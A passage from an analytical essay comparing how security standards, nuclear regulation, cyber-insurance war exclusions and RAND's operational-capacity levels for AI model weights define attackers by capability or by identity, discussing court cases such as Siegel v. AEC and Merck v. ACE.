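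The points system isn't to blame for the missed flaw, because evaluators can only score attacks they have thought of. A VAN.5 certificate therefore means that a competent laboratory searched for a few months and found no successful attack that scored below 31, but an attacker can keep searching for as long as the product is in use. The 80 evaluations also probably amounted to far fewer than 80 independent searches. When a product is built on a certified chip, its evaluators, under ENISA's rules, rely on the chip's earlier evaluation instead of repeating it, so an oversight in that evaluation can carry over to theirs.

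EUCLEAK is weaker evidence of how much danger YubiKey owners were in. Roche demonstrated the attack in a laboratory, which doesn't show that any thief had used it. A thief would have to take a particular person's device, open it, measure it and preferably return it before the owner noticed and cancelled it. The smart card table gives few or no points for these steps because it assumes that the attacker can obtain samples and study them without a time limit. ENISA's document does allow for cancellation in one case, treating an attack that takes a week as impractical if the system deactivates a card's keys within days of a reported loss.

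If the certificates had named attackers by identity and promised safety "from criminals but not from states", they would have been just as wrong, because a private laboratory found the flaw with equipment that a small criminal gang could afford. That promise would also have been harder to refute, because Roche is not a criminal and the manufacturer could have argued that no criminal had his skills.

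### Industrial security levels in IEC 62443

Operators of factories, power grids and waterworks often use IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Under the scheme, as IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes it, the operator divides a plant into zones of equipment and the "conduits" that connect them, then sets a target security level for each according to its risk. The levels run from SL 0, which requires no particular protection, to SL 4. (RAND's security levels for AI model weights use the same abbreviation for a different scale.)

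PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* gives the standard's wording, in which a single phrase describes the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. Teachers and vendors often pair each phrase with a kind of person. The right-hand column below comes from OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes.

| Level | Violation the system must withstand | Attackers named in the lecture notes |
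|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | Casual or accidental |
| SL 2 | Intentional, with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation | Script kiddies, disgruntled employees |
| SL 3 | Intentional, with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial systems and moderate motivation | Hacktivists, organised crime |
| SL 4 | Intentional, with sophisticated means, extended resources, skills specific to industrial systems and high motivation | Nation-states, APT groups |

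These phrases are easier to use than a points table. A plant manager can read the four levels in a minute and choose one for the control room and another for the car park barrier. But "moderate resources" is as vague as NIST's adjectives.

The wording also implies that the four attributes rise together. Under the Common Criteria, an attacker can make up for a lack of skill with time or equipment, but IEC 62443 has no obvious level for someone with high motivation, generic skills and almost no money. Including motivation in the level is another problem, because motivation depends on the target. A gang might be indifferent to a bakery's ovens but highly motivated to shut down a refinery that could pay a ransom, though its abilities are the same in both cases.

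The identity labels sometimes don't match the standard's descriptions. The lecture notes put disgruntled employees at SL 2, where the standard describes attackers with generic skills and low motivation. But a control engineer with a grudge knows the plant's systems in detail, which is an SL 3 skill, and may be more motivated to damage the company than any professional criminal. PLCnext, a manufacturer's documentation for industrial controllers, describes SL 2 attackers as "individuals and companies with generic security knowledge", which would exclude the engineer. A manager who read only the lecture notes might conclude that an SL 2 system was safe from her.

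## Exclusions by identity in nuclear regulation and cyber insurance

Lecturers illustrate IEC 62443's levels with kinds of attackers, which a plant manager can ignore. But in US nuclear regulation and in insurance policies, the attacker's identity is part of the binding text, and it can determine whether a company must build a barrier or whether its insurer must cover the losses from an attack. Courts have ruled on both kinds of wording.

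### A reactor 25 miles from Miami

Early in 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two nuclear reactors at Turkey Point, on Biscayne Bay. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, wanted the regulator, then called the Atomic Energy Commission, to consider the danger of a bombing attack from Cuba. The licensing board let him take part in the hearing and asked the Commission whether enemy attack was relevant. The Commission replied that it did not require special design features against enemy attack and was about to turn that practice into a rule. When Siegel tried to question witnesses about enemy attack, the board upheld objections.

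The rule took effect in October 1967 as section 50.13 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* still listed it in July 2026. Under this Nuclear Regulatory Commission section, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, a company applying for a reactor licence need not provide features "for the specific purpose" of protecting against attacks or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The words "other person" extend the exclusion beyond governments, but the section doesn't define "enemy" or distinguish an enemy from an ordinary criminal.

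Siegel challenged both the construction permits and the rule. The D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) records the Commission's three reasons for the rule. First, civilian companies could not predict how an enemy would attack or design a defence against it. Second, the country had always left such defence to its military, so that all citizens shared the burden. Third, much of the relevant information was secret, and the Commission thought it unwise to discuss the rest in public hearings. Only the second reason depends on who the attacker is, because a privately funded air raid would be just as hard for a utility to design against as a state's.

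The court ruled against Siegel on 6 August 1968. The judges found no sign that Congress had ordered the Commission to consider enemy action. They also saw no conflict between Congress's purposes and the Commission's view that such a burden would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of nuclear power. Applicants still had to prove their plants secure against their own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity". The judges ruled on the Commission's legal powers and made no finding about what a Cuban bomb would do to Turkey Point.

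Siegel had also argued for considering the danger from 1970 to 2011, when the reactors would be running, rather than the danger in 1967. This is a problem for any design rule based on the attacker's identity, because a company builds a reactor decades before anyone can know who will attack it or whom the United States will then regard as an enemy.

### The attackers a plant must defeat

Section 50.13 covers attackers that a plant's designers may ignore, and a separate rule describes those the plant must be able to defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote the first such description, called a "design basis threat", in 1977. It covered saboteurs with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* says these threats describe in general terms "the attributes of potential adversaries", against whom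 a plant must defend "with high assurance". The table shows section 50.13 beside the current design basis threat for sabotage, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (section 73.1 of Title 10).

| | Design basis threat (73.1) | Enemy exclusion (50.13) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Not given | "An enemy of the United States", government or other person |
| Numbers | One group, several groups, individuals or a mixture, through one or more entry points | Not given |
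| Training | Military skills; willing to kill or be killed; able to find the equipment that matters | Not given |
| Weapons | Hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy; explosives; incapacitating agents | Not given |
| Vehicles | Land and water vehicles, including vehicle bombs | Not given |
| Inside help | An informed insider who passes on information, disables alarms or joins the attack | Not given |
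| Cyber attack | Included | Not given |
| Effect | The plant must defend itself | The applicant need not design against it |

The public text doesn't specify a number of attackers. An earlier version in the Code of Federal Regulations referred to an assault by "several persons", and the current one mentions groups and individuals without limiting their number. After 11 September 2001, the Commission issued emergency orders on how plants should improve their security, but these orders are not public. An outsider can therefore judge what kind of attackers a plant should stop, but not how many.

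The two rules overlap. If a foreign government sent six soldiers with automatic rifles, a truck bomb and a bribed guard, the attack would match the design basis threat item by item, and the soldiers would also be enemies of the United States.

The nuclear industry raised this conflict in 1994, when the Commission added vehicle bombs to the threat that plants must prepare for. The change followed an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the 1993 vehicle bombing of the World Trade Center. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the industry argued that the enemy rule excused plants from this duty. The Commission rejected the argument, reasoning that putting up a vehicle barrier is far more practical than defending against a missile. It said the enemy rule was meant to spare companies the work that belongs to the nation's defence establishment.

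The Commission gave the same answer when it revised the design basis threat again in 2007. It wrote that the threat does not focus on the "identity, sponsorship, or nationality" of the attackers. A plant must be ready for any attack that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against, whether or not anyone would call the attacker an enemy of the state, so the threat includes the six soldiers. The identity exclusion is still in the regulations, but the Commission now reads it as an exclusion of certain weapons.

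### Aircraft after 2001

The Commission had to decide what to do about hijacked airliners in the same revision. In 2004 a campaign group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, asked it to require plants to withstand an attacking force equal to that of 11 September, including attacks by boat and by air. The group proposed "beamhenge", a ring of steel beams around the key buildings, with cables and netting strung between the beams. In 2005 Congress told the Commission to consider twelve factors when revising the threat, including "water-based and air-based threats".

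The final rule of March 2007 added attackers willing to die, coordinated groups, boats and cyber attacks, but left out aircraft. The campaign organisation Public Citizen, the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and the State of New York asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the omission.

The court refused in July 2009, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. The majority reasoned that guards can fight attackers who get out of a truck, but have nobody to fight after a plane hits a building. Guards could attack the plane beforehand only with anti-aircraft weapons, which private companies cannot have. An airliner used as a weapon resembles a missile, so the reasoning behind the enemy rule applied to it, and the court did not have to decide whether a hijacker is an enemy of the United States. The court also accepted the Commission's judgment that the public had adequate protection, because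 other federal agencies would prevent most attacks and measures at the plants would limit the damage from the rest.

Judge Sidney Thomas agreed that the Commission could limit the rule to what private guards can reasonably handle. But he objected that it had failed to mention studies that contradicted its reassuring conclusion, including one in which Argonne National Laboratory warned of "serious damage if not total meltdown". He also asked why the Commission required barriers against truck bombs but would not consider them against aircraft. The majority replied that the Commission had adopted the truck barriers as an extra precaution, beyond the legal minimum. Thomas had the stronger argument about the missing studies. The judges were arguing about engineering records, so further engineering work could settle much of their disagreement, but it could not settle whether hijackers count as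 enemies.

The majority added in a footnote that the Commission could no longer ignore enemy attack as freely as the Siegel court had allowed, given its own design basis threats and Congress's 2005 instructions. The Commission dealt with aircraft separately. In February 2009 it announced a rule requiring applicants for new reactors to assess how well their designs would avoid or limit the effects of a large airliner's impact. A security rule published that March required plants to have procedures for specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

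### NotPetya and Merck's insurers

Siegel had drawn part of his argument from the Price-Anderson amendments of 1957, which arranged insurance and government compensation for people injured by a reactor accident. The amendments excluded claims arising from an act of war, but a congressional committee expected them to cover sabotage if somebody could show that it was not an act of war. People injured by identical explosions could therefore be compensated or not, depending on who had planted the bomb.

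Private insurers have used war exclusions since the eighteenth century, when Lloyd's of London introduced them into policies for ships. The best-known attempt to apply one to a cyberattack followed NotPetya, malware that struck on 27 June 2017. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) describes how it spread. Intruders had broken into the Ukrainian maker of M.E. Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government, and hidden a backdoor in the program's updates. The drug company Merck installed the updates on a server in Ukraine. Once released, NotPetya infected about 10,000 of the company's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, halting some production.

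NotPetya encrypted a computer's files and then displayed an offer to sell the key, as ordinary criminal ransomware does, and some victims paid within hours. It reached at least 64 countries and hit companies including the Russian oil producer Rosneft. A victim looking at its own screens would have had little reason to suspect a government, especially Russia's.

Merck had "all risks" property policies with a combined limit of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, military forces or their agents. That wording combines an identity with a kind of conduct, and the insurers had to prove both. In March 2018, about nine months after the attack, most of them warned Merck that they might rely on the exclusion. Merck sued on 2 August 2018, and later that month most of the insurers refused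 to pay. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely behind the malware. Merck disputed the attribution. Some insurers settled, and by the time of the appeal eight remained, with $699,475,000 at stake.

The trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge reasoned that insurers knew both states and private groups carried out cyberattacks, yet had kept the exclusion's wording nearly unchanged for years, so Merck could reasonably take it to mean traditional warfare. The appeal court upheld the ruling on 1 May 2023. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a civilian accounting company and its civilian customers did not qualify, whether a private actor or a government had launched it. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and put the burden of proof on the insurer.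 Neither court decided whether Russia was responsible, because the answer would not have changed the outcome. The appeal judges also declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion would cover.

Older cases had depended on who the attacker was. In 1974 a federal court refused to apply a war exclusion to a Pan Am airliner taken to Beirut by two hijackers and later destroyed by an explosion, because "war" in insurance meant hostilities between governments or bodies acting as governments. In 2019 another court held that exclusions for war and warlike action did not apply to Hamas's rocket fire from Gaza, because Hamas was not a sovereign power. Presumably the same rockets would have counted as war if a national army had fired them.

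*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by the law firm Kennedys, argued that the Merck trial ruling was wrong because the judge had read an undefined notion of "traditional" war into the policy, neglected the word "hostile" and relied on cases older than the internet. The policy's phrase "in time of peace" gives this criticism some support. But the insurers wanted "hostile" to include any act of ill will with a government behind it. Merck's cover for malicious damage to its computers would then have depended almost entirely on who the attacker was, which Merck could not observe.

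### Lloyd's writes the state into the policy

Insurers could avoid the argument about warlike conduct by naming state-backed cyberattacks in their exclusions. Lloyd's, the London market where groups of investors called syndicates underwrite policies, required this in Market Bulletin Y5381 of 16 August 2022. From 31 March 2023, every standalone cyber policy had to exclude losses from state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023).

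The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the market's underwriters, had already drafted four model exclusions in 2021. They applied to a "cyber operation", defined as the use of a computer system "by or on behalf of" a state, according to the law firm Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022). To establish whether a state was involved, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* used as its "primary but not exclusive factor" whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located attributed the operation to another state. This test works tolerably for a company with all its computers in one country, but for malware that reaches 64 countries it could depend on 64 governments, some of them silent and some in disagreement. The 2021 clauses also let the insurer withhold payment until the attribution was settled, according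 to Insurance Journal's *Whither War and Cyber Operation Exclusions?* (2023).

The Lloyd's Market Association revised the clauses in January 2023, and the most important changes concerned attribution. Under its *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, the insurer and the customer consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available to them. That may include a government's official attribution, which no longer comes first. The insurer still bears the burden of proof. The new text also refers to people acting at a state's "direction or under its control", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*. Insurance Journal therefore interpreted one of the revised clauses as leaving out patriotic hackers who attack a foreign country on their own initiative. If such a group attacked a customer, the insurer's payment could depend on whether an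 official had given an order.

The Association also published versions with no attribution provision, which Clifford Chance says do not satisfy Lloyd's. The reinsurer Munich Re drafted its own clause, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), which relies for attribution on the government of the "impacted state", the country that the attack has seriously damaged. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists a clause from the insurer Beazley that has no attribution provision, and notes that underwriters who use it must explain their expectations to Lloyd's.

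Most of the wordings exclude only some state-backed attacks. S&P Global, citing the broker Willis Towers Watson, reported that many buyers believed the Association's wordings excluded all state cyber activity, when only one of them does. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), a May 2024 bulletin by Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, sorted the clauses then in use into seven types. Type 6 covered temporary exemptions and Type 7 covered policies with no adequate clause. Lloyd's has been phasing both out. The other five types are as follows.

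| Type | State-backed attacks that the policy excludes | Lloyd's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them, in war or peace | Allowed |
| 2 | Those that are part of a war, and others that significantly impair a state | Allowed |
| 3 | As Type 2, but losses outside the impaired state stay covered if the attack was not part of a war | Allowed |
| 4 | As Type 3, but losses outside the warring states stay covered even in a war | Barred from January 2025 |
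| 5 | As Type 2 or 3, but with two other tests in place of "significant impairment": a state's response by force, and broad damage to infrastructure | Allowed |

The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* excludes attacks that are part of a war or of immediate preparations for one, and attacks that turn a country into an "impacted state". The association's *LMA5567A* (2023) defines an impacted state as one that suffers a major detrimental effect on its security or defence, or on its functioning through disruption to an essential service such as health care or utilities.

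If Merck had held these policies in 2017, exclusion No. 1 would have required the insurers to prove only that Russia was behind NotPetya, with Kroll's report as evidence, and the meaning of "warlike" would not have mattered. Under No. 3, they would also have had to show that the attack was part of a war or had impaired some state, most obviously Ukraine. Under Munich Re's clause, Merck could still have claimed for its computers outside Ukraine if Ukraine was the only impacted state and the attack was not part of a war. The insurers would have argued that it was part of one, since there was armed conflict in eastern Ukraine at the time. The new clauses would probably have helped the insurers, but the courts would have had to decide whether Russia was responsible, which the New Jersey judges did not need to do.

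No published judgment seems to have applied the new clauses yet. In late August 2026, the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber war clauses* page still listed the 2022 and 2024 bulletins as the governing ones. Many insurers outside Lloyd's use an older standard war exclusion, NMA464, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*. Their customers could end up making Merck's argument again in courts that the New Jersey decision does not bind.

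### Who names the attacker, and when

The Commission decides in advance which kinds of attack a nuclear plant's guards must defeat, so nobody has to identify the attacker to apply the rules. Anyone who disagrees with the Commission's choice can challenge it in court before an attack takes place, as Public Citizen did. If section 50.13 worked by identity alone, the guards would have to establish who was behind an attack before they knew whether stopping it was their job.

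When an insurance policy excludes attacks by states, the attacker is identified after the damage, and whether it was a state or a gang determines whether the insurer owes the customer a large sum. A government may have better evidence than either of them, but it has diplomatic reasons for speaking or keeping quiet. When the appeal court ruled in Merck's case, almost six years after the attack, no court had found who did it. A company buying cover can't resolve this by being careful, because its engineers can estimate what a week without computers would cost but not whether the attackers will be working for a government.

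The excluded attacks in nuclear regulation now differ physically from the covered ones. A missile or an airliner needs defences that a truck does not, and an inspector can see which defences a plant has. But an attack excluded under a Lloyd's clause may be identical to a covered one. If a criminal gang had released NotPetya for money, the code, its spread through Merck's network and Merck's losses would have been the same. Clauses of Types 2 to 5 also depend on the consequences of the attack or on a wider war, so they exclude fewer ordinary attacks than Type 1. But they still exclude an attack only if the attacker is a state or acts for one.

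The best argument for identity wording is that it marks where somebody else's responsibility begins. An electricity company cannot and should not own an air force. When the regulator excuses the company from resisting foreign powers, it assigns that job to the armed forces, which taxpayers fund. The Defense Science Board used similar reasoning when it left protection against the strongest states partly to deterrence. An exclusion of this kind involves no prediction about the enemy's strength, and a reader can ask whether the body now responsible is doing its job. The Ninth Circuit asked this and relied on evidence that federal agencies were coordinating their plans with the Commission and the plants.

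Insurers make a parallel argument about losses they cannot price. An insurer collects premiums from many customers and depends on their not all suffering losses in the same year. War can cause losses for many of them at once, and in an earlier case that the Merck judges quoted, a New Jersey court explained that war exclusions exist because nobody can evaluate the risk. Turk makes a version of this argument for cyberattacks. A state may want to disrupt another country, so it may design its attacks to cause failures that affect thousands of policyholders at once, whereas a gang that wants ransoms generally needs its victims to stay in business.

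This defence fits the nuclear rule better than the insurance clauses. The duty to stop hijacked aircraft passes to the government whoever the hijackers are, so the Commission could drop the question of identity without changing who is responsible for what. The model clauses take the loss away from the insurer without assigning it to anyone else, so the customer bears it unless a government chooses to help. State backing is also an imprecise marker for a loss too big to insure. Turk concedes that other attacks can also pose systemic risk and that many state-backed attacks pose none. A Type 1 clause excludes the loss when a state spy copies one company's designs, though the insurer could easily afford it. The same clause covers a criminal worm that shuts hospitals and banks across a continent, which might ruin the insurer.

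## RAND's five operational capacity levels for AI model weights

The scheme most readily available to AI developers comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, and it was written for one kind of theft, the copying of a model's weights. For the report, a team led by Sella Nevo interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at leading AI companies. Copying is tempting because it avoids the expense of training, which the report cites as a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computers and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fill in.

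RAND ranks attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level is meant to stop attacks at the operational capacity level with the same number.

### Five sizes of operation

Each budget in the table is the most that the attackers spend on one operation, apart from any infrastructure they already own.

| Level and title | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
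|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure; no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access. Insiders have far less money and skill but significant access |
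| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with experience in hacking, spying, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades; the same state resources |

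From the lowest level to the highest, headcount rises a thousandfold and budget a millionfold. The figures are rough, and RAND describes the levels as thresholds on a continuum. It is unclear from the definition of OC4 whether its budget has to cover salaries. If it does, very little would be left for equipment or bribes, because the budget comes to $100,000 for each of its 100 people for the year.

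RAND rates operations, so one attacker can appear at several levels. A capable hacking group counts as OC2 when it attacks at random or gives a target low priority, and may reach OC3 when it tries hard. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Rating operations removes an ambiguity in the Defense Science Board's tiers, where excluding Tier V could mean excluding strong states or only their strongest methods. A developer that excludes OC5 from its security claim leaves out a few very large operations, so it can't cite the exclusion if a state gets in with a phishing email.

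### Titles and definitions

Several of the titles sound like identity labels, but RAND says that each is "an intuitive example" of who might fall into the category and that the definition beneath it "supersedes" the title. A terrorist organisation that put 100 trained people and $10 million into a year-long operation would therefore be at OC4, although RAND lists well-resourced terrorists among its examples for OC3. A small country's intelligence service that assigned ten people for a few months would be at OC3, despite belonging to a state.

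RAND's wording mostly avoids the Board's problem of tiers that only states can enter, even though the definitions of OC4 and OC5 mention "state resources". Each level covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" its description, so the description is an upper limit. A private team of 100 hackers with no legal cover would fall in OC4, because it would be stronger than OC3's ten professionals and weaker than the full OC4 description.

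The rule is easily lost when people shorten the scheme. RAND's own definition of SL3 is a system that can likely thwart "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". This repeats OC3's title but leaves out the ten people and the $1 million. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes the levels as running from "opportunistic, financially driven criminals" to "highly resourced nation-state operations", although OC1's typical member is a hobbyist, who may not want money. Readers who see only the short versions, including those in AI developers' policies, could mistake the scale for a list of identities.

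An auditor can test a claim about OC3 almost directly, because its definition is close to the earlier example of ten intruders with one million dollars and six months. A test at OC4 would cost ten times as much, and she can't lawfully tap a telephone network or blackmail the staff. Claims about the top two levels have to rely on expert judgement.

### Scoring 38 ways to steal a model

RAND's researchers collected 38 "attack vectors", ways of getting closer to the weights that range from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins. They included a vector if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were still secret.

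The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each level. Each point covers a 20-percentage-point range in the chance of success, so a 1 means up to 20% and a 5 means more than 80%. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The researchers showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate one another. RAND calls the published scores a "center of mass" of these opinions, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

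RAND asked everyone to make the same assumptions:

- A single operation attacks a single target.
- The target is an average technology company with ordinary, widely available defences. If the vector consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the company has that defence.
- The attack succeeds if it directly helps the thief towards the weights, even if further steps remain.
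- The attacker must be willing to carry it out, given the cost and the risk, as well as able to.
- The score belongs to whichever actor in the class is best at that attack.

Because of these assumptions, the scores probably overstate the danger to a developer with better defences than the average company. They also mix capability with intent, which NIST's guide keeps on separate scales. For example, the strongest states have enough soldiers to take over the site, but OC5 gets only a 2 for military takeover, probably because few governments would risk it.

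The last assumption, that a score describes the best attacker in its category, is uncertain. A note under RAND's score table describes the attacker as "a single arbitrary actor" from the category. The difference could be large in OC3, where a score of 4 for bribery may fit a rich syndicate without indicating what a lone employee could do.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
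| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having many zero-days ready to use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

RAND counts eight attack vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. In the score table, eight vectors first rise above 1 at OC4: deliberate backdoors in security products, reconstructing a model from its outputs, side-channel attacks, evading physical access controls, penetrating hardened hardware, armed break-in, getting an agent hired, and leverage over the organisation itself. A ninth, military takeover, first does so at OC5. Most of these attacks depend more on agents, burglars or influence than on programming skill, so a company that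 judged attackers only by their software would miss most of what separates OC4 from OC3.

Some of these low scores are open to question. RAND gives OC3 a 1 for getting an agent hired, even though OC3 includes industrial espionage organisations with up to $1 million to spend and applying for a job costs almost nothing.

### From scores to security levels

RAND (2024) used the scores to decide which defences belong at which security level. A measure against a vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on that vector. For instance, leverage over the organisation first scores above 1 at OC4, so the vetting of investors appears at SL4. The researchers adjusted the lists through further rounds of consultation, partly because defences interact and partly because a sound system needs backups in case one defence fails. Each level includes the measures of the levels below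 it.

| Level | What the system should achieve | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart OC1 | Multifactor authentication; best-effort encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most OC2 | Weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely thwart OC3 | Software interfaces that make copying harder; insider threat programme; two independent layers of security |
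| SL4 | Likely thwart most OC4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 | Completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top secret material; eight independent layers |

A company that says it has reached SL3 can therefore mean either that it has carried out the listed measures or that it can stop an OC3 operation, which is the level's definition. An inspector can check the measures without considering attackers. RAND describes the lists as its estimate of the minimum requirements and as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company could complete the SL3 list and still lose its weights to ten professionals through a forgotten copy, which is one of the 38 attack vectors. A good claim would state separately which measures are in place and which attackers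 the company can stop.

RAND's standard is weaker at SL5 than at the lower levels. At SL1 through SL4, the system should "likely" succeed, though at SL2 and SL4 only against most operations. SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this of the system. If an OC5 operation succeeded the day after a company made that claim, the claim could still have been plausible when the company made it, so it is hard to see what would refute it. The weaker wording fits the state of the art. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But a safety case that relies on SL5 shouldn't treat theft by a leading state as ruled out.

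The experts also disagreed much more about what was feasible for OC4 and OC5 than for OC1 to OC3. They were especially divided on side-channel attacks and on access to many zero-days at once. On defences, one view was that the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while some experts claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A published score of 3 for OC5 could hide disagreement this wide.

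More interviews might not narrow the range by much, because evidence about the strongest attackers is scarce. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who estimates from public cases will therefore underestimate the threat, and people with secret knowledge can't share their evidence. The experts agreed much less about what an operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion could do than about what one with OC1's $1,000 could do, even though the budgets are stated with equal precision.

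### One scale for several factors

RAND acknowledges that its single scale is a simplification, since an attacker's funding, skill, staff, access and infrastructure don't always rise together. Each level is defined to include all the capacities of the levels below it. RAND wanted ordered levels because AI companies were starting to match stricter security to more capable models, which requires a ranking.

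Some attackers don't fit RAND's levels well. Three intruders with $50,000 and three years have more time than OC4 but far fewer people than OC3. The Common Criteria would convert their extra months into points and compare the total with other attacks. RAND offers no such conversion, and tells readers to choose the category that fits best and adapt their defences where the scores don't match the threat they expect. That works for a security team planning its own defences, but less well in an exclusion, because the developer and its critics may choose different categories after a theft.

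#### Employees in OC3

RAND acknowledges that the insiders in OC3 have much less money and expertise than the ten outside professionals. It groups them together because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The defensive measures only partly overlap, and SL3 combines both sets. So OC3 membership depends partly on how much the defender must invest, while the other levels depend on the attacker's capabilities.

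The arrangement is convenient for budgeting, but it means that a lower claim such as "secure against OC2" excludes the company's own staff, perhaps without readers noticing. RAND points out that SL2 does not cover insiders and calls them "one of the biggest risks" at that level. The claim covers a professional hacker with $10,000 but not a researcher with a grudge, no budget and permission to use the weights.

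#### Attacks already paid for

The budgets are also harder to apply when the attacker is a state. Analysts often measure security by the price of an attack, and RAND gives the example of $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit that runs code through the Chrome browser. A state that already has the exploit can reuse it with little further spending beyond staff time, though each use risks exposing it. If an agency used it in 50 operations, the $500,000 would come to $10,000 per operation, which is OC2's entire budget.

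RAND allows for this by listing infrastructure separately from money. An operation that costs $10,000 but draws on decades of tools and access is far beyond OC2. Quoting the dollar figures alone, as in "it would cost a thief $10 million", is misleading because it leaves out that infrastructure. RAND's sums also can't be compared with the Defense Science Board's, because the Board estimated the cost of building a capability and RAND estimates the cost of using it once.

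### One operation or a hundred

RAND's scores and security levels both describe the outcome of a single operation, but a developer wants to know whether anybody will steal the weights this year. RAND warns that when many attempts are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score.

If an SL4 system gave each OC4 operation a 2% chance of success (an invented figure) and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one theft in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The system would thwart 98% of operations, which surely counts as "most", but it would probably still lose the weights. To keep the total risk below 10% over 100 attempts, it would have to hold each attempt's chance of success to about one in a thousand.

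The number of attempts is the weakest input. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it has many targets besides AI companies. If it aimed five of those operations at one developer, the same 2% would give a yearly risk of about 10%. Several states might be interested in the same company, which would raise the risk further.

It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent. If all the attackers depend on the same kind of flaw and the developer's systems don't have it, they will all fail, and the risk over 100 attempts could be much nearer to 2% than to 87%. The chance of success can also rise or fall between attempts, because a failed intruder knows more the next time and a defender who catches one can repair the gap. The calculation is still a good reason to ask that any claim based on these levels state a time period and an assumed number of attempts.

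The same arithmetic applies to the word "infeasible". A vector that scores 1 may have up to a 20% chance of success, and RAND's rule does not by itself require a defence against it at that level. If each attempt has a 15% chance, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 80% of the time. Each success is only one useful step against an averagely defended company, so the chance of losing the weights would be lower. But RAND gives the most 1s for amateurs and opportunists, who are numerous.

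### Secrets that fit in a conversation

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels to the theft of "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reprints the 2024 definitions of OC1 to OC5 with the numbers unchanged. The definitions still specify numbers of people, although AI agents can now do some of the attackers' work.

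Weights are enormous files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, but an insight may be a few sentences long and exist in code, slides and researchers' heads. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new, such as drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former staff.

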